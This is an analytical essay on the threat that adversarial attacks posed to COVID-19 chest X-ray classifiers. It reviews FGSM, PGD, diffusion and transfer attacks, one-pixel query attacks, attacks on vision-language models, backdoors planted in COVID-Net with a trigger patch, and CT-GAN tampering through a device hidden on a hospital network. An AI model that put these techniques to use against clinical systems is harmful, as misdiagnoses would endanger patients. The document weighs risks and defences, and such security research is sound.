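COVID-Net had an unusual design. Many other research groups used transfer learning, adapting networks already trained on everyday photographs to read X-rays. In *Vulnerability in Deep Transfer Learning Models to Adversarial Fast Gradient Sign Attack*, Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021) tested two popular networks of this kind, VGG16 and Inception-v3. They argued that such systems are convenient targets because many groups build on the same few public networks, and because standard positioning and exposure make X-rays highly uniform.

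The researchers had 268 X-rays, 141 of them from COVID-19 patients, and kept 54 for testing. Before the attack, VGG16 got one of the 54 wrong and Inception-v3 got none wrong. The researchers then used the fast gradient sign method to compute a separate perturbation for each image. The grey levels in the table are based on the assumption that they scaled brightness from 0 to 1.

| $\epsilon$ | Grey levels out of 255 | VGG16, correct out of 54 | Inception-v3, correct out of 54 |
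|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.03 | 52 (96.3%) | 54 (100%) |
| 0.001 | 0.26 | 51 (94.4%) | 49 (90.7%) |
| 0.003 | 0.77 | 40 (74.1%) | 36 (66.7%) |
| 0.005 | 1.3 | 16 (29.6%) | 31 (57.4%) |
| 0.009 | 2.3 | 9 (16.7%) | 30 (55.6%) |
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 4 (7.4%) | 30 (55.6%) |

The two figures that Pal, Gupta and colleagues emphasise, 16.67% and 55.56% at $\epsilon$ = 0.009, are the accuracy that remained after the attack. Readers can easily mistake them for the accuracy lost, as at least one later paper seems to have done. In a comparison of attacks, *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning* lists the result as an accuracy drop of up to 7.41%, but that is the accuracy VGG16 had left at $\epsilon$ = 0.01, after a drop of about 91 percentage points.

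The abstract of the original paper contains the same kind of slip. According to the abstract, VGG16's probability for the correct class can fall to 0.24. In the detailed results, the probability falls by 0.24 on average, from 0.997 to 0.754, across images that the network still classified correctly.

Inception-v3 appears to have held up better, but it got only 30 of 54 X-rays right, and a program that called every X-ray COVID-19 would have got 28. Oddly, its accuracy fell until $\epsilon$ = 0.007 and then stayed constant. The images it still got right had an average probability of 1.000000 for the correct class before the attack. When the probability is that close to 1, the gradient can be so small that the computer rounds it to zero, which leaves the attack no direction in which to change the image. Pal, Gupta and colleagues describe Inception-v3 as robust to the attack on these images,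 but it is at least as likely that the attack failed for a technical reason and that PGD or some other method would have lowered its accuracy further.

The test set had only 54 images, so each one changes the accuracy by almost two percentage points. Because they had so few images, Pal, Gupta and colleagues also used the same ones for validation and testing, so the near-perfect accuracy before the attack is probably an overestimate. Neither problem could explain a fall from 53 correct answers to nine.

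The same attack on CT scans cut Inception-v3's accuracy from 84% to 40% at $\epsilon$ = 0.0007. On the same assumption about brightness, that is a change of less than a fifth of a grey level. Saving the image in a file with 256 grey levels would round the change away, so this result may not hold outside the program that computed it. The X-ray result at $\epsilon$ = 0.009 does not have this problem.

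Both teams judged by eye that their perturbations were invisible. Pal, Gupta and colleagues saw no difference at $\epsilon$ = 0.009 but did at 0.08 (about 20 grey levels). Neither team asked radiologists to pick out the altered X-rays in a blind test.

Rahman, Hossain and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples*, attacked a wider range of programs that researchers had proposed for managing the pandemic, including some that read X-rays and CT scans and others that checked camera images for face masks or social distancing. They found that models without a defence against adversarial perturbations remained vulnerable. Their paper, published in August 2020, was evidence that the weakness wasn't limited to COVID-Net.

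### Chest X-ray models in 2025 and 2026

These experiments are several years old, and 152 COVID-19 images would be too few to build a chest X-ray classifier today. The weakness has persisted as datasets have grown, however. *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026) reports misdiagnoses by a COVID-19 X-ray classifier at $\epsilon$ = 0.021, or about five grey levels if brightness is scaled from 0 to 1. The perturbation was close to the larger limit that Hirano and colleagues used, and was again invisible on inspection.

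Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed recent results for chest X-rays in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*. They attacked three common types of network, DenseNet, ResNet and EfficientNet, on two tasks. One task was to detect atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and the other was to detect many diseases at once. The table shows the AUC, for which 0.5 is no better than guessing.

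| Task | Attack | DenseNet | ResNet | EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | None | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| | Fast gradient sign | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| | PGD | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| | Diffusion | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Many diseases | None | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| | Fast gradient sign | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| | PGD | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| | Diffusion | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

The older attacks reduced every network's performance to roughly chance level when it was tested on many diseases. On atelectasis alone, they ruined DenseNet's performance but hardly affected ResNet or EfficientNet. Those two may have been more robust on the simpler task, but PGD, normally the stronger attack, did slightly less damage to both than the fast gradient sign method, which suggests that PGD's settings were too weak for a fair test.

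The fast gradient sign method also left obvious noise all over the X-rays in this experiment, which a radiographer might well have noticed. How visible a perturbation is depends on how large the attacker makes it.

The newer diffusion attack uses a diffusion model, a program that generates images by removing noise step by step, guided by a text description. Pal, Narayanan and colleagues compress the X-ray, add noise to it and have the model reconstruct it from a prompt that contains one made-up word. They then use the classifier's gradient to adjust how the model interprets the prompt until the classifier misdiagnoses the reconstructed X-ray. The attack sets no fixed limit on how much a pixel may change and relies on the diffusion model to keep the result looking like a real X-ray.

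This makes it harder to know whether an attack was really adversarial, because the program may have added or removed signs of disease. Pal, Narayanan and colleagues therefore had a clinician compare the images. The clinician's interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of the atelectasis images but for only 73.8% of the images in the task with many diseases. In the other 26.2%, the classifier may have been right to change its answer. The published results also include no comparison with X-rays that went through the diffusion model without an attack, so the reconstruction itself could have caused some of the damage.

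Medical imaging research has meanwhile moved towards foundation models, which developers train on large collections of images and then adapt to many tasks. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes several for chest X-rays. Ray-DINO, for example, was trained on 863,000 images, more than 60 times as many as COVID-Net. Others, such as ELIXR and MAIRA-1, connect an image-encoding network to a large language model. Systems that combine images and text, called vision-language models, can answer questions about an X-ray or draft a report on it.

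Attacks also work on the vision-language models that researchers have tried. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) measured how often its attack caused a misdiagnosis on a set of medical images. In one example, the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to classify a chest X-ray as normal, COVID-19, viral pneumonia or lung opacity. It chose lung opacity with high confidence. After they changthe image imperceptibly, it chose COVID-19, also with high confidence, so its stated confidence gave no sign that anything was wrong. They did not need GPT-4.1's parameters to compute the change, because it was designed to transfer between models.

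*When Background Matters* (2026) reports another transferable attack, with examples from GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and several openly available models, some of them medical. In its chest X-ray example, the attack changed important clinical details in the model's answer, which still identified the image as a chest X-ray. A reader who checked only whether the answer described the right kind of image would have missed the error. These examples show that such errors are possible, but not how common they are. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

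In *SafeMed-R1*, Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025) tested a medical vision-language model on questions about eight kinds of medical image. Under attack, a version they had trained to resist attacks answered 84.45% of the questions correctly. This was 59 percentage points higher than the version they compared it with, which must therefore have scored only about 25%. These figures combine all eight kinds of image, so the result for chest X-rays alone may be better or worse.

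None of these attacks targeted Ray-DINO, ELIXR or MAIRA-1, so the case that chest X-ray foundation models are vulnerable rests on how they work. They still turn pixels into numbers through layers of arithmetic, and anyone who has the parameters can compute a gradient through those layers. In a vision-language model, the language half receives only the numbers that the image half computes from the X-ray, so a perturbation that distorts those numbers can cause errors in the whole system's output. Training on more images makes a model more accurate on ordinary X-rays, but gives no particular reason to expect that it will resist a change chosen to cause an error.

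None of these experiments, early or recent, tested qXR, XraySetu or CAD4COVID-XRay, which reached patients during the pandemic. If those products used neural networks like the ones in the experiments, some small perturbation could probably fool them. Only a test of each product could show how large the perturbation would have to be, and whether it would make infected patients appear healthy as readily as it made healthy patients appear infected.

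## What access an attacker would need

The researchers who fooled COVID-Net had its parameters on their own computers and could change any image file they liked. Someone attacking a hospital would start with neither advantage, so they would have to learn enough about the hospital's model to compute a perturbation that works on it, then get the perturbed X-ray into the hospital's systems before the model analyzed it. They could instead corrupt the model before the hospital installed it. The argument's third premise is that someone could have done one of these things.

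### Open and closed models

COVID-Net's developers published their network so that others could check it and build on it, and several groups did. *Backdoor Attacks to Deep Neural Network-Based System for COVID-19 Detection* (Matsuo and Takemoto, 2021) lists the advantages of publication: outside researchers can reproduce the results, development goes faster, and a hospital can share a trained model when privacy rules stop it from sharing patients' X-rays. But publication also gives an attacker the parameters, which a white-box attack needs, and many of the training images.

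A company that keeps its model secret makes a white-box attack much harder. It also stops outside researchers from looking for weaknesses, so a hospital has to rely on the company's own claims about how robust the product is. As a compromise, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, advise developers of clinical tools to withhold the design and the details of the training data, but not the methods and data they used to evaluate the tool. They also recommend unusual designs and private training images, which an attacker would find harder to imitate, but concede that both could make the tool somewhat less accurate.

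An attacker can often guess part of a model's design even when it is kept secret. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, point out that nearly all the most successful published systems for reading medical images adapted one of a few standard networks. An attacker who guesses the right network can train a stand-in for the hospital's model, create images that fool it, and rely on transfer, the tendency of such images to fool similar models too.

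### Transfer from a stand-in

Finlayson and colleagues measured how much less effective an attack is when the attacker lacks the target model's parameters. They adapted a standard network, ResNet-50, to detect pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can make it collapse) in ChestX-ray14, a large public collection of chest X-rays. They then attacked the network with PGD, first using its own parameters and then using those of a separately trained network of the same type.

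| X-rays | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 94.9% | 0.937 |
| White-box attack | 0% | 0.000 |
| Transfer from the copy | 15.1% | 0.014 |

The 94.9% accuracy overstates how well the classifier worked. As a control, the researchers covered part of each image with a patch made from an ordinary X-ray. The AUC fell to 0.539, little better than guessing, but accuracy was still 92.1%. Both figures can be true only if most of the test images belonged to one class, presumably the healthy one. A program that never reported a pneumothorax would probably have scored about 92%.

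An AUC of 0.014 means the classifier nearly always gave a healthy patient a higher pneumothorax score than a patient with a pneumothorax. Not knowing the classifier's parameters made the attack only slightly less effective.

However, the copy had the same design as its target and, as Bortsova and colleagues note, the same training data. An outsider attacking a commercial product would probably have neither, so Bortsova and colleagues varied the two separately. They also used ChestX-ray14, training DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3 networks to recognise 14 conditions. They limited the perturbations to about two and a half grey levels. The table gives average AUCs for the target model.

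| The stand-in's network type | Both models pre-trained on photographs? | The stand-in's training X-rays | AUC without attack | AUC under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as target | Yes | Same as target | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| Different | Yes | Same as target | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Same as target | No | Same as target | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| Same as target | No | Different | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Different | No | Same as target | 0.75 | 0.64 |
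| Different | No | Different | 0.75 | 0.65 |

Pre-training on the same photographs makes two networks more alike, which is probably why attacks transferred better between them. Without pre-training, attacks built on a stand-in network of a different type did much less damage, and it hardly mattered whether the training X-rays also differed. Randomly shuffling the perturbation's pixels, which kept the noise at the same strength, left the AUC at 0.75.

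Even the last row of the table overstates how well an outside attacker would do, because the "different" X-rays still came from the same collection, and a company's private images would differ more. Bortsova and colleagues also noticed that perturbations of this strength were already faintly visible on X-rays, and concluded that medical systems may not be very easy to attack without inside knowledge. They tested only non-targeted attacks. Hiding an infection requires a targeted attack, which might transfer less well.

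Akhtom, Singh and Chew (2024), in *Unveiling Hidden Variables in Adversarial Attack Transferability on Pre-Trained Models*, tested whether perturbations computed on one COVID-19 classifier, a ResNet-50, would fool another, an EfficientNet-B0. They trained both on the same 5,259 X-rays, half of them from COVID-19 patients. With the fast gradient sign method at $\epsilon$ = 0.01, the EfficientNet-B0 reported COVID-19 in 1,095 of the 2,628 healthy people, and at $\epsilon$ = 0.05 in all of them. It did not miss any infected patients at any strength, so this attack could have caused false alarms but not hidden an infection.

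It isn't clear that transfer caused these errors. At $\epsilon$ = 0.01, the EfficientNet-B0 made 1,095 errors on the perturbed images, while the ResNet-50, the model they were computed for, made only 444. An attack is normally weaker on a model it wasn't computed for, but this one was stronger. The EfficientNet-B0 may have reported COVID-19 whenever an image was disturbed, as COVID-Net tended to do under random noise. Akhtom and colleagues' results tables include no test with random noise, which would settle the matter. The number of images also suggests that they tested the models on the same X-rays they had trained them on.

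### Learning from the model's answers

An attacker who can submit images to the model and see its scores doesn't need a stand-in model, because changes in the scores show which alterations help. *One-pixel attacks* work this way, searching for a single pixel whose alteration changes the diagnosis. *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* reports that such attacks could succeed on nearly every type of medical image tested, and that attacks on several pixels also worked on COVID-19 images. These results show that each collection contains vulnerable images, but not that most images are vulnerable.

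The number of queries limits this approach. Measuring the effect of each pixel separately takes about 50,000 queries for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Better methods need far fewer, but even a few thousand would have stood out at a service as small as XraySetu. A staff member with access to a hospital's own installation could have run many more unnoticed, unless the software kept a log that someone read.

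Secrecy would have made an attack on a product such as qXR harder and probably less reliable, but not impossible. The attacker would still have needed access to the images.

### From the X-ray machine to the report

A digital X-ray starts at the detector, which passes the image to a workstation operated by a radiographer. At this stage, patients can move or leave a necklace on, but they cannot set the brightness of individual pixels. They have more control if they bring earlier images from another hospital on a disc, since anyone who has had the disc could have changed the files. A doctor who sends in a picture, as users of the phone-based service did, also controls the file.

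The workstation sends the image, usually in the standard DICOM format, to the PACS (picture archiving and communication system), where the hospital stores its medical images. Radiographers, IT staff and visiting engineers may have legitimate access to some part of this system. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) cites a report that attributed 56% of cyberattacks on healthcare to insiders. An intruder would have to break in first, but the PACS is usually connected to the rest of the hospital's network so that doctors on the wards can open images.

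The classifier then reads a copy of the image, on the hospital's computers or on the supplier's. The supplier, or someone who had broken into its systems, could change the image, the model or the result. Finally, the result goes into a report or the patient's record, where anyone with permission to edit it could change the wording without altering the X-ray. Finlayson and colleagues argue that verifying the image at every stage would be very expensive because there are so many possible attackers along the way.

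An attacker would also have to alter the X-ray before the classifier reads it, which may be within minutes. A universal perturbation, prepared in advance, would save time.

Bortsova and colleagues assumed that the perturbed image goes straight into the network. Clinical software may first shrink the image and adjust its brightness or contrast, which could weaken a change of two or three grey levels. An attacker who knew these steps could allow for them, so they would hinder outsiders most.

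### Altering scans inside a hospital

To test how well one hospital protected its images, Mirsky and colleagues entered its radiology department at night, with the hospital's permission, and hid a small computer between a CT scanner and the PACS. Installing it took 30 seconds. They then scanned a medical dummy and found they could intercept and manipulate the images, which crossed the network without effective encryption. Within ten minutes they also captured the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members.

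The company that supplied the PACS software, which had more than 2,000 installations worldwide, told Mirsky and colleagues that its customers did not encrypt this traffic because encryption was not common practice. The break-in tested only one hospital, before the pandemic, and required someone to enter the building. But X-ray machines send their images to the same kind of system, so the weakness was not limited to CT.

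In a separate experiment, the team used generative adversarial networks (GANs) to add lung tumours to real patients' CT scans or remove them. In a GAN, one network produces fake images while another learns to spot them. "Adversarial" refers to this contest, and the changes to the scans were not adversarial perturbations.

Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, read 80 scans without knowing that some had been altered. A cancer-detection program that had won a million-dollar competition read the same scans.

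| Altered scans | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour added, reported as cancer | 29 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Tumours removed, reported as clear | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 26 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

The radiologists missed the cancer in 81 (90%) of the 90 readings where the team had removed it. Mirsky and colleagues give higher averages, 94% in their introduction and 95.8% in their results, possibly because they counted tumours as well as patients. On the unaltered scans, the radiologists made one mistake in 60 readings.

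The team then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. Added tumours still deceived them in 60% or 70% of cases, and removals in 87% or 90%, as the paper gives different figures in different places. The warning helped with added tumours but made little difference to removals.

Adding signs of COVID-19 to a chest X-ray, or removing them, would be a different task from adding or removing a tumour, because a tumour is a compact lump, while the cloudy patches of COVID-19 often spread through both lungs. An X-ray is a single flat image, so it may be easier to alter than the hundreds of slices in a CT scan, but Mirsky and colleagues did not try to alter one.

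### Image servers open to the internet

Some hospitals and clinics have image servers that anyone on the internet can reach. The security company Rapid7 explains that DICOM was designed for protected clinical networks, where other systems control access. Researchers have been finding exposed servers for more than a decade. Ridley (2015), in *Image security remains 'significant global problem'*, reports that Oleg Pianykh of Harvard Medical School found nearly 2,800 DICOM servers without a firewall, more than 700 of which accepted outside connections.

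During the pandemic, the company CybelAngel found over 45 million medical images without encryption or password protection on more than 2,140 servers in 67 countries, according to AuntMinnie's *45M medical images are accessible online*. Many servers remain exposed. Huq and Alves, in *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, counted 3,627 exposed servers in more than 100 countries and found that most made little use of DICOM's security functions. *DICOMHawk* (2026) cites another survey that found nearly 4,000 exposed devices holding more than 43.5 million patient records.

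These searches used different methods, so the rising numbers don't prove that exposure is getting worse. Some of the servers may also be decoys. DICOMHawk, for example, is software that imitates an image server to attract attackers so that researchers can study what they do, and an internet scan can count such decoys as hospital servers.

Most of the counts measure whether a stranger could connect to a server or read its images. To change a diagnosis, the stranger would need to alter an image on its way to the classifier, which is harder than copying an old one from the archive, though Rapid7 cites research in which exposed servers also lacked safeguards against modification. The searches do not link any exposed server to a hospital that used a COVID-19 classifier. They show that some intruders could have reached medical images in 2020, but not that they could have reached X-rays at such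 a hospital before the classifier read them.

### Corrupted models

An attacker who can't access the hospital's images in transit might instead access its model and plant a backdoor, so that a small mark on an X-ray overrides the signs of disease in the lungs.

Matsuo and Takemoto planted backdoors in COVID-Net. They split a public collection of X-rays into halves, each with about 7,000 training images and 150 test images. In the first half, they added a bright square of 5 by 5 pixels to the lower right corner of about 10% of the 480-by-480-pixel training images and changed the labels. They then trained COVID-Net further on that whole half.

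Next, they simulated an innocent user who downloads the corrupted model and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on their own images. For this they used the second half of the collection, unmarked and correctly labeled. The table shows how often the attack succeeded on marked test images and how accurate the models were on unmarked ones. For the first three attacks, success means that the model chose the target class.

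| Attack | Success before fine-tuning | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Success after fine-tuning | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target "normal" | 99.3% | 88.7% | 80.7% | 91.3% |
| Target "pneumonia" | 99.3% | 78.7% | 60.0% | 96.0% |
| Target "COVID-19" | 100% | 87.3% | 73.3% | 90.7% |
| Any wrong answer | 86.7% | 91.3% | 11.3% | 86.7% |

(The paper prints the last two figures in the bottom row the other way round, but its text gives a success rate of about 10% after fine-tuning.)

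As with the targeted perturbations, the success rates include images that already belonged to the target class. These made up a third of the test set, so a backdoor with no effect would have "succeeded" about 33% of the time. The 80.7% for "normal" is 121 of the 150 images. Even if the model classified all 50 normal and all 50 pneumonia images as normal, it must have done the same with at least 21 of the 50 COVID-19 images. Fine-tuning had weakened the backdoor considerably, but the mark could probably still hide a large share of infections.

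Before fine-tuning, a hospital might have noticed that the corrupted models were less accurate than the original COVID-Net, which scored 94.3%. After fine-tuning, the three with targeted backdoors scored between 90.7% and 96.0%, so a hospital that tested them on ordinary X-rays would have had little reason to suspect them.

A later study suggests that the attacker need not know that anyone will use the model for X-rays. *Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Transfer Learning from Natural Images* (2022) describes experiments in which researchers planted backdoors in ten standard networks trained on everyday photographs, then fine-tuned the networks for other tasks, including detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays. The backdoors generally survived, with success rates above 90% in some cases, and a common detection method failed to find them in the two types of network the researchers checked.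 They did not survive to any useful extent in VGG-16, VGG-19 and MobileNet. VGG-16 had done very badly against the fast gradient sign method, so a network that is easy to fool with one kind of attack may resist another.

With a backdoor, the attacker does not have to compute a perturbation for each model or patient, but someone still has to put the mark on the X-ray. Matsuo and Takemoto added it digitally and did not test whether an object in the X-ray beam would have the same effect. The attacker also has to get the corrupted model adopted. This is easier in an open project with many contributors than in a company that trains its own model, although a company that starts from a public network takes on some of the same risk. There is no sign that any tool used on patients was backdoored.

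### Swapping the image or editing the report

Someone who can alter an X-ray on its way to the classifier has simpler options than an adversarial perturbation. They could replace it with another patient's X-ray, or edit the report instead. If these methods work just as well, neural networks' vulnerability to perturbations adds little to a danger hospitals already faced, and better network security would be the remedy for all three attacks.

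Finlayson and colleagues argue that biomedical images, including X-rays, are often as distinctive as fingerprints. Software could compare a new X-ray with the patient's earlier ones to check that they show the same person. It could also search previous submissions for images of that person under another name. An adversarial perturbation leaves the ribs, heart and other identifying features unchanged, so the altered X-ray would pass both checks.

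These checks can catch swapped images only if someone runs them, and Finlayson and colleagues describe them as something developers could build, not as normal practice. Comparing a new X-ray with the patient's past images also requires the hospital to have some. Many people who came to a fever clinic or testing van in 2020 probably had no earlier X-ray on file. If a patient did have one, an attacker could substitute an image from before the illness, which would show the right person with healthy lungs. A search for exact copies might catch that swap.

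An identity check might well accept a scan in which most of the patient's image is left in place. Mirsky and colleagues, for example, changed only small regions of each scan. Crude tampering is easier to catch. When they pasted real tumours into ten scans automatically, without a GAN to blend them in, a radiologist who was looking for fakes spotted all ten but also called three genuine scans fake.

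The reply also does not cover an attacker who edits the report instead of the image. Perturbing the image has a different advantage over this. If someone becomes suspicious and runs the software again on the same image, it will give the same wrong answer, and the attack will look like an ordinary mistake. If the report had been edited, running the software again would expose the change.

A perturbation is therefore most useful to an attacker when the software's answer has consequences by itself but an expert may inspect the image later. The COVID-19 tools were rarely used in that way. At SevenHills, a radiologist reviewed every report and would have seen the patient's real lungs, so adding or removing visible signs of disease would have deceived him more effectively. Mumbai's clinics and the doctors who used XraySetu usually had no radiologist, so swapping in another patient's X-ray would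 probably have worked just as well as a perturbation. The main exception is an attack on many patients at once. Repeated swaps would leave the same few X-rays under many names, while a universal perturbation could be added to each patient's own X-ray.

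## Who would have a reason to attack

Someone with the necessary access would still need a reason to use it, which is the argument's fourth premise. Many people could gain from a false COVID-19 result, but they would have reason to tamper with an X-ray only if the tool's output would get them what they wanted and tampering was easier or safer than the alternatives.

### Medical billing

The motive argued for in most detail is money. American insurers pay hospitals and doctors according to codes that record each patient's diagnosis and treatment. Some providers "upcode", choosing the codes that allow the largest bill, and insurers spend millions of dollars looking for codes they consider unjustified. Finlayson and colleagues expected insurers to start refusing to pay for some treatments until an algorithm had confirmed the diagnosis. Anyone who could secretly influence the algorithm could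 then affect whether the insurer paid.

One of their examples is a dermatologist in Florida who received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. To prevent such fraud, an insurer might run every photograph of a mole through a classifier before approving surgery. A dishonest doctor could perturb the photographs so that the classifier always labeled them cancerous. If the doctor did this only with borderline moles, an expert reviewing the case would struggle to prove the diagnosis wrong.

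Finlayson and colleagues thought the same could happen with chest X-rays, because a positive result often justifies a CT scan, a biopsy or surgery, all of which pay better. Conversely, an insurer that had to cover an operation whenever a classifier found a disease could save money by perturbing mildly abnormal images so that the classifier found it less often.

These scenarios were set in the future. A year later, Finlayson wrote in *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019) that he could find no insurer or regulator using image-reading software to approve anything, and that attacks on imaging systems were not yet very realistic. The policy paper itself, *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), published in *Science*, concentrated on insurance claims instead of images. Insurers already used machine learning to make a first decision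 on claims, and providers were learning by trial and error which combinations of billing codes insurers would pay for. Finlayson told Axios that this could be considered a form of "proto-adversarial attacks" (*A blind spot for medical AI*, 2019).

He expected doctors to balk at sending an insurer another patient's image, for moral as well as legal reasons, but he expected many to feel more comfortable rotating or rescaling a genuine image, or picking the most favourable of several. Even picking a favourable image counts as an adversarial attack under the definition he used, if the doctor does it to influence the algorithm.

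Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, objected that doctors also manipulate what they enter to correct a system's mistakes. He called this a workaround and pointed out that nobody can tell it from an attack when the true diagnosis is unknown. The true diagnosis was unknown in many COVID-19 cases because PCR missed some infections. A doctor convinced that a patient with a negative PCR result was infected might have submitted whichever X-ray got the higher score, and might have been right about the infection. Slee also thought the *Science* paper paid too little attention to how insurers manipulate the system.

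### Medicare's extra payment for COVID-19

During the pandemic, Medicare, the very large US public insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over, paid hospitals more for patients with COVID-19. Medicare pays a set amount for each hospital stay, which it calculates by multiplying the hospital's base rate by a weight for the type of case. In March 2020, Congress raised the weight by 20% for patients diagnosed with COVID-19.

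The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Generally Paid Acute-Care Hospitals for Inpatient Stays for Medicare Enrollees* (2023) covers 166,107 claims for stays that began between September and November 2020. Medicare had paid $2.7 billion for them, or about $16,000 each. A supplement that raises a payment by a fifth makes up a sixth of the new total, so it was probably worth less than $3,000 for an average stay.

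At first, a hospital could have claimed this money dishonestly without a positive test. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, the official coding guidance accepted the provider's own documentation that the patient had COVID-19, so a false entry in the patient's record would have been enough. A perturbed X-ray could at most have supported the false diagnosis if an auditor later questioned it.

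For patients admitted from 1 September 2020, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, began requiring a positive viral test in the medical record, either molecular (such as PCR) or antigen, for the supplement (*New Waivers for Inpatient Prospective Payment System (IPPS) Hospitals*, 2020). If a later review found no such test, CMS would take the supplement back. An X-ray could not meet this requirement, so a manipulated one could no longer help a hospital claim the supplement.

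The new rule still left a simpler way to commit fraud. Hospitals could manually enter a positive result from another organisation if the test had taken place within 14 days of admission, so a dishonest hospital could have entered a result for a test that never happened.

American officials worried about false billing. Robert Redfield, then director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, told a congressional hearing in July 2020 that there was "some reality" to the idea that hospitals preferred diagnoses that paid more. But when the auditors had 149 of the claims reviewed, they found three that broke the rules, mainly because of clerical errors. Medicare had overpaid a total of $18,911 on those three.

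The audit covered only stays after the test requirement began, so it provides no evidence about the spring and summer of 2020, when a false diagnosis was easiest to bill. A sample of 149 could also easily miss fraud that affected one claim in several hundred.

### Travel and isolation

Many travellers had a reason to want a false negative. By early 2021, a growing number of countries required proof of a negative test from people arriving from high-risk areas. Europol's *The illicit sales of false negative COVID-19 test certificates* (2021) describes the forgeries that followed. Sellers charged €150 to €300 for a certificate at Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris, £100 in the UK, €50 to €60 in the Netherlands and as little as €40 in Spain. Europol also had information that members of an Irish organised crime group were using a phone app to falsify results.

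French police arrested a woman and six men over the sales in Paris. The sellers risked up to five years in prison and a fine of up to €375,000 (Euronews, 2021).

The trade in fake test certificates shows that people would pay for a false negative and that criminals would supply one, but the criminals forged the certificate without tampering with the test. They needed only a good printer, some software and, in the British case, the name of a real laboratory. Perturbing an X-ray would have been far more work and would not have helped, because travellers had to show a negative test certificate.

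An X-ray score mattered more to people in Mumbai's quarantine centres, where it helped staff decide who should isolate or stay in quarantine. Someone with a job or children to get back to had a reason to want a low score. But patients did not handle the image files, so they would have needed a staff member's help. The staff member could have X-rayed somebody else under the patient's name or written down a different result, without knowing anything about neural networks.

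Some people may have wanted a positive result instead, for example to claim sick pay, but forging a test result or doctor's note would have been easier than attacking the AI tool.

### Case counts

Hirano and colleagues warned that attacks could distort case counts. Someone might have had a political reason to do this, such as an official who wanted an outbreak to look smaller or an opponent who wanted it to look worse.

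An X-ray tool would have been a poor way to do either. Health authorities generally counted a case as confirmed only after a laboratory test, so an X-ray result could affect the count only by changing who got tested. The tools were also used too little to change national counts much. XraySetu had produced about 1,200 reports by early June 2021, when India was recording roughly 100,000 new cases a day. Even if every report had been wrong and had counted as a case, they would have added up to fewer cases than India was recording every half hour.

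The effect could have been larger within one city. In Mumbai, where the software helped choose whom to test, an attack that made infected people look healthy would have reduced the number of tests, and so the number of confirmed cases. But an official with enough influence over the programme to arrange this could instead have ordered fewer tests or delayed publishing the results. Someone outside the government who wanted to frighten the public could have posted a false figure online instead of attacking the software.

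### Extortion and sabotage

Criminals attacked hospitals during the pandemic. In March 2020, a cyberattack forced the University Hospital in Brno, which ran one of the Czech Republic's main COVID-19 testing laboratories, to shut down its computer network and postpone surgeries. In May 2021, Ireland's health service switched off its computer systems nationwide because of a ransomware attack, in which criminals encrypt files and demand payment to unlock them.

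These attacks blocked access to computers and did not rely on fooling a classifier. They can also start with a single phishing email. *Poisoned pixels, phishing, prompt injection* (Behrends, 2026), a report from a European radiology congress, describes one that put a county's health service back on pen and paper for months.

Adversarial perturbations are badly suited to extortion because they are hard to notice, and a victim has to know about the damage before paying. An attacker could announce that some X-rays were altered and demand money to reveal which ones. This might frighten a hospital, but the attacker could make the same threat after swapping images or editing reports, or without having done anything. The hospital could also switch off the classifier and have doctors read the X-rays, whereas it has no equally simple response to ransomware that locks all its records.

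A saboteur or an employee with a grudge might want to do harm without asking for money. A perturbation suits this motive best, because the error it causes could look like an ordinary mistake. But the attacker would have to want to hurt patients, have the necessary skill and access, and choose a method that works only if nobody corrects the diagnosis.

### How seriously Finlayson took the threat

In the FAQ, Finlayson said that people might, in some circumstances, use adversarial attacks to hurt patients by interfering with diagnoses, but he didn't think this was particularly likely. He noted that researchers had known how to hack pacemakers for more than a decade, and he did not see many people motivated to do it.

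The comparison with pacemakers is a strong argument against sabotage as a motive. Interfering with a pacemaker could harm a patient directly, whereas a false negative on a chest X-ray causes harm only if the doctor relies on it and no later test corrects it. Someone who wanted to kill a patient but had not attacked pacemakers would have little reason to attack X-ray classifiers. The comparison is a weaker argument against fraud, because hacking a stranger's pacemaker doesn't bring in an insurance payment.

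Finlayson also answered "Nowhere close!" to the question of whether adversarial attacks were the biggest concern about machine learning in healthcare. The first concerns that came to his mind were models used on patients unlike those they were trained on, and models that learn the routines of a healthcare system instead of the signs of a disease. He also mentioned discrimination, overdiagnosis and the loss of jobs.

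Such failures can happen without an attacker. CAD4COVID-XRay, for example, did much worse in Lesotho and South Africa than in the Dutch emergency department. Anyone with a limited budget for testing these tools in 2020 would have had good reason to try them on local patients before worrying about attackers.

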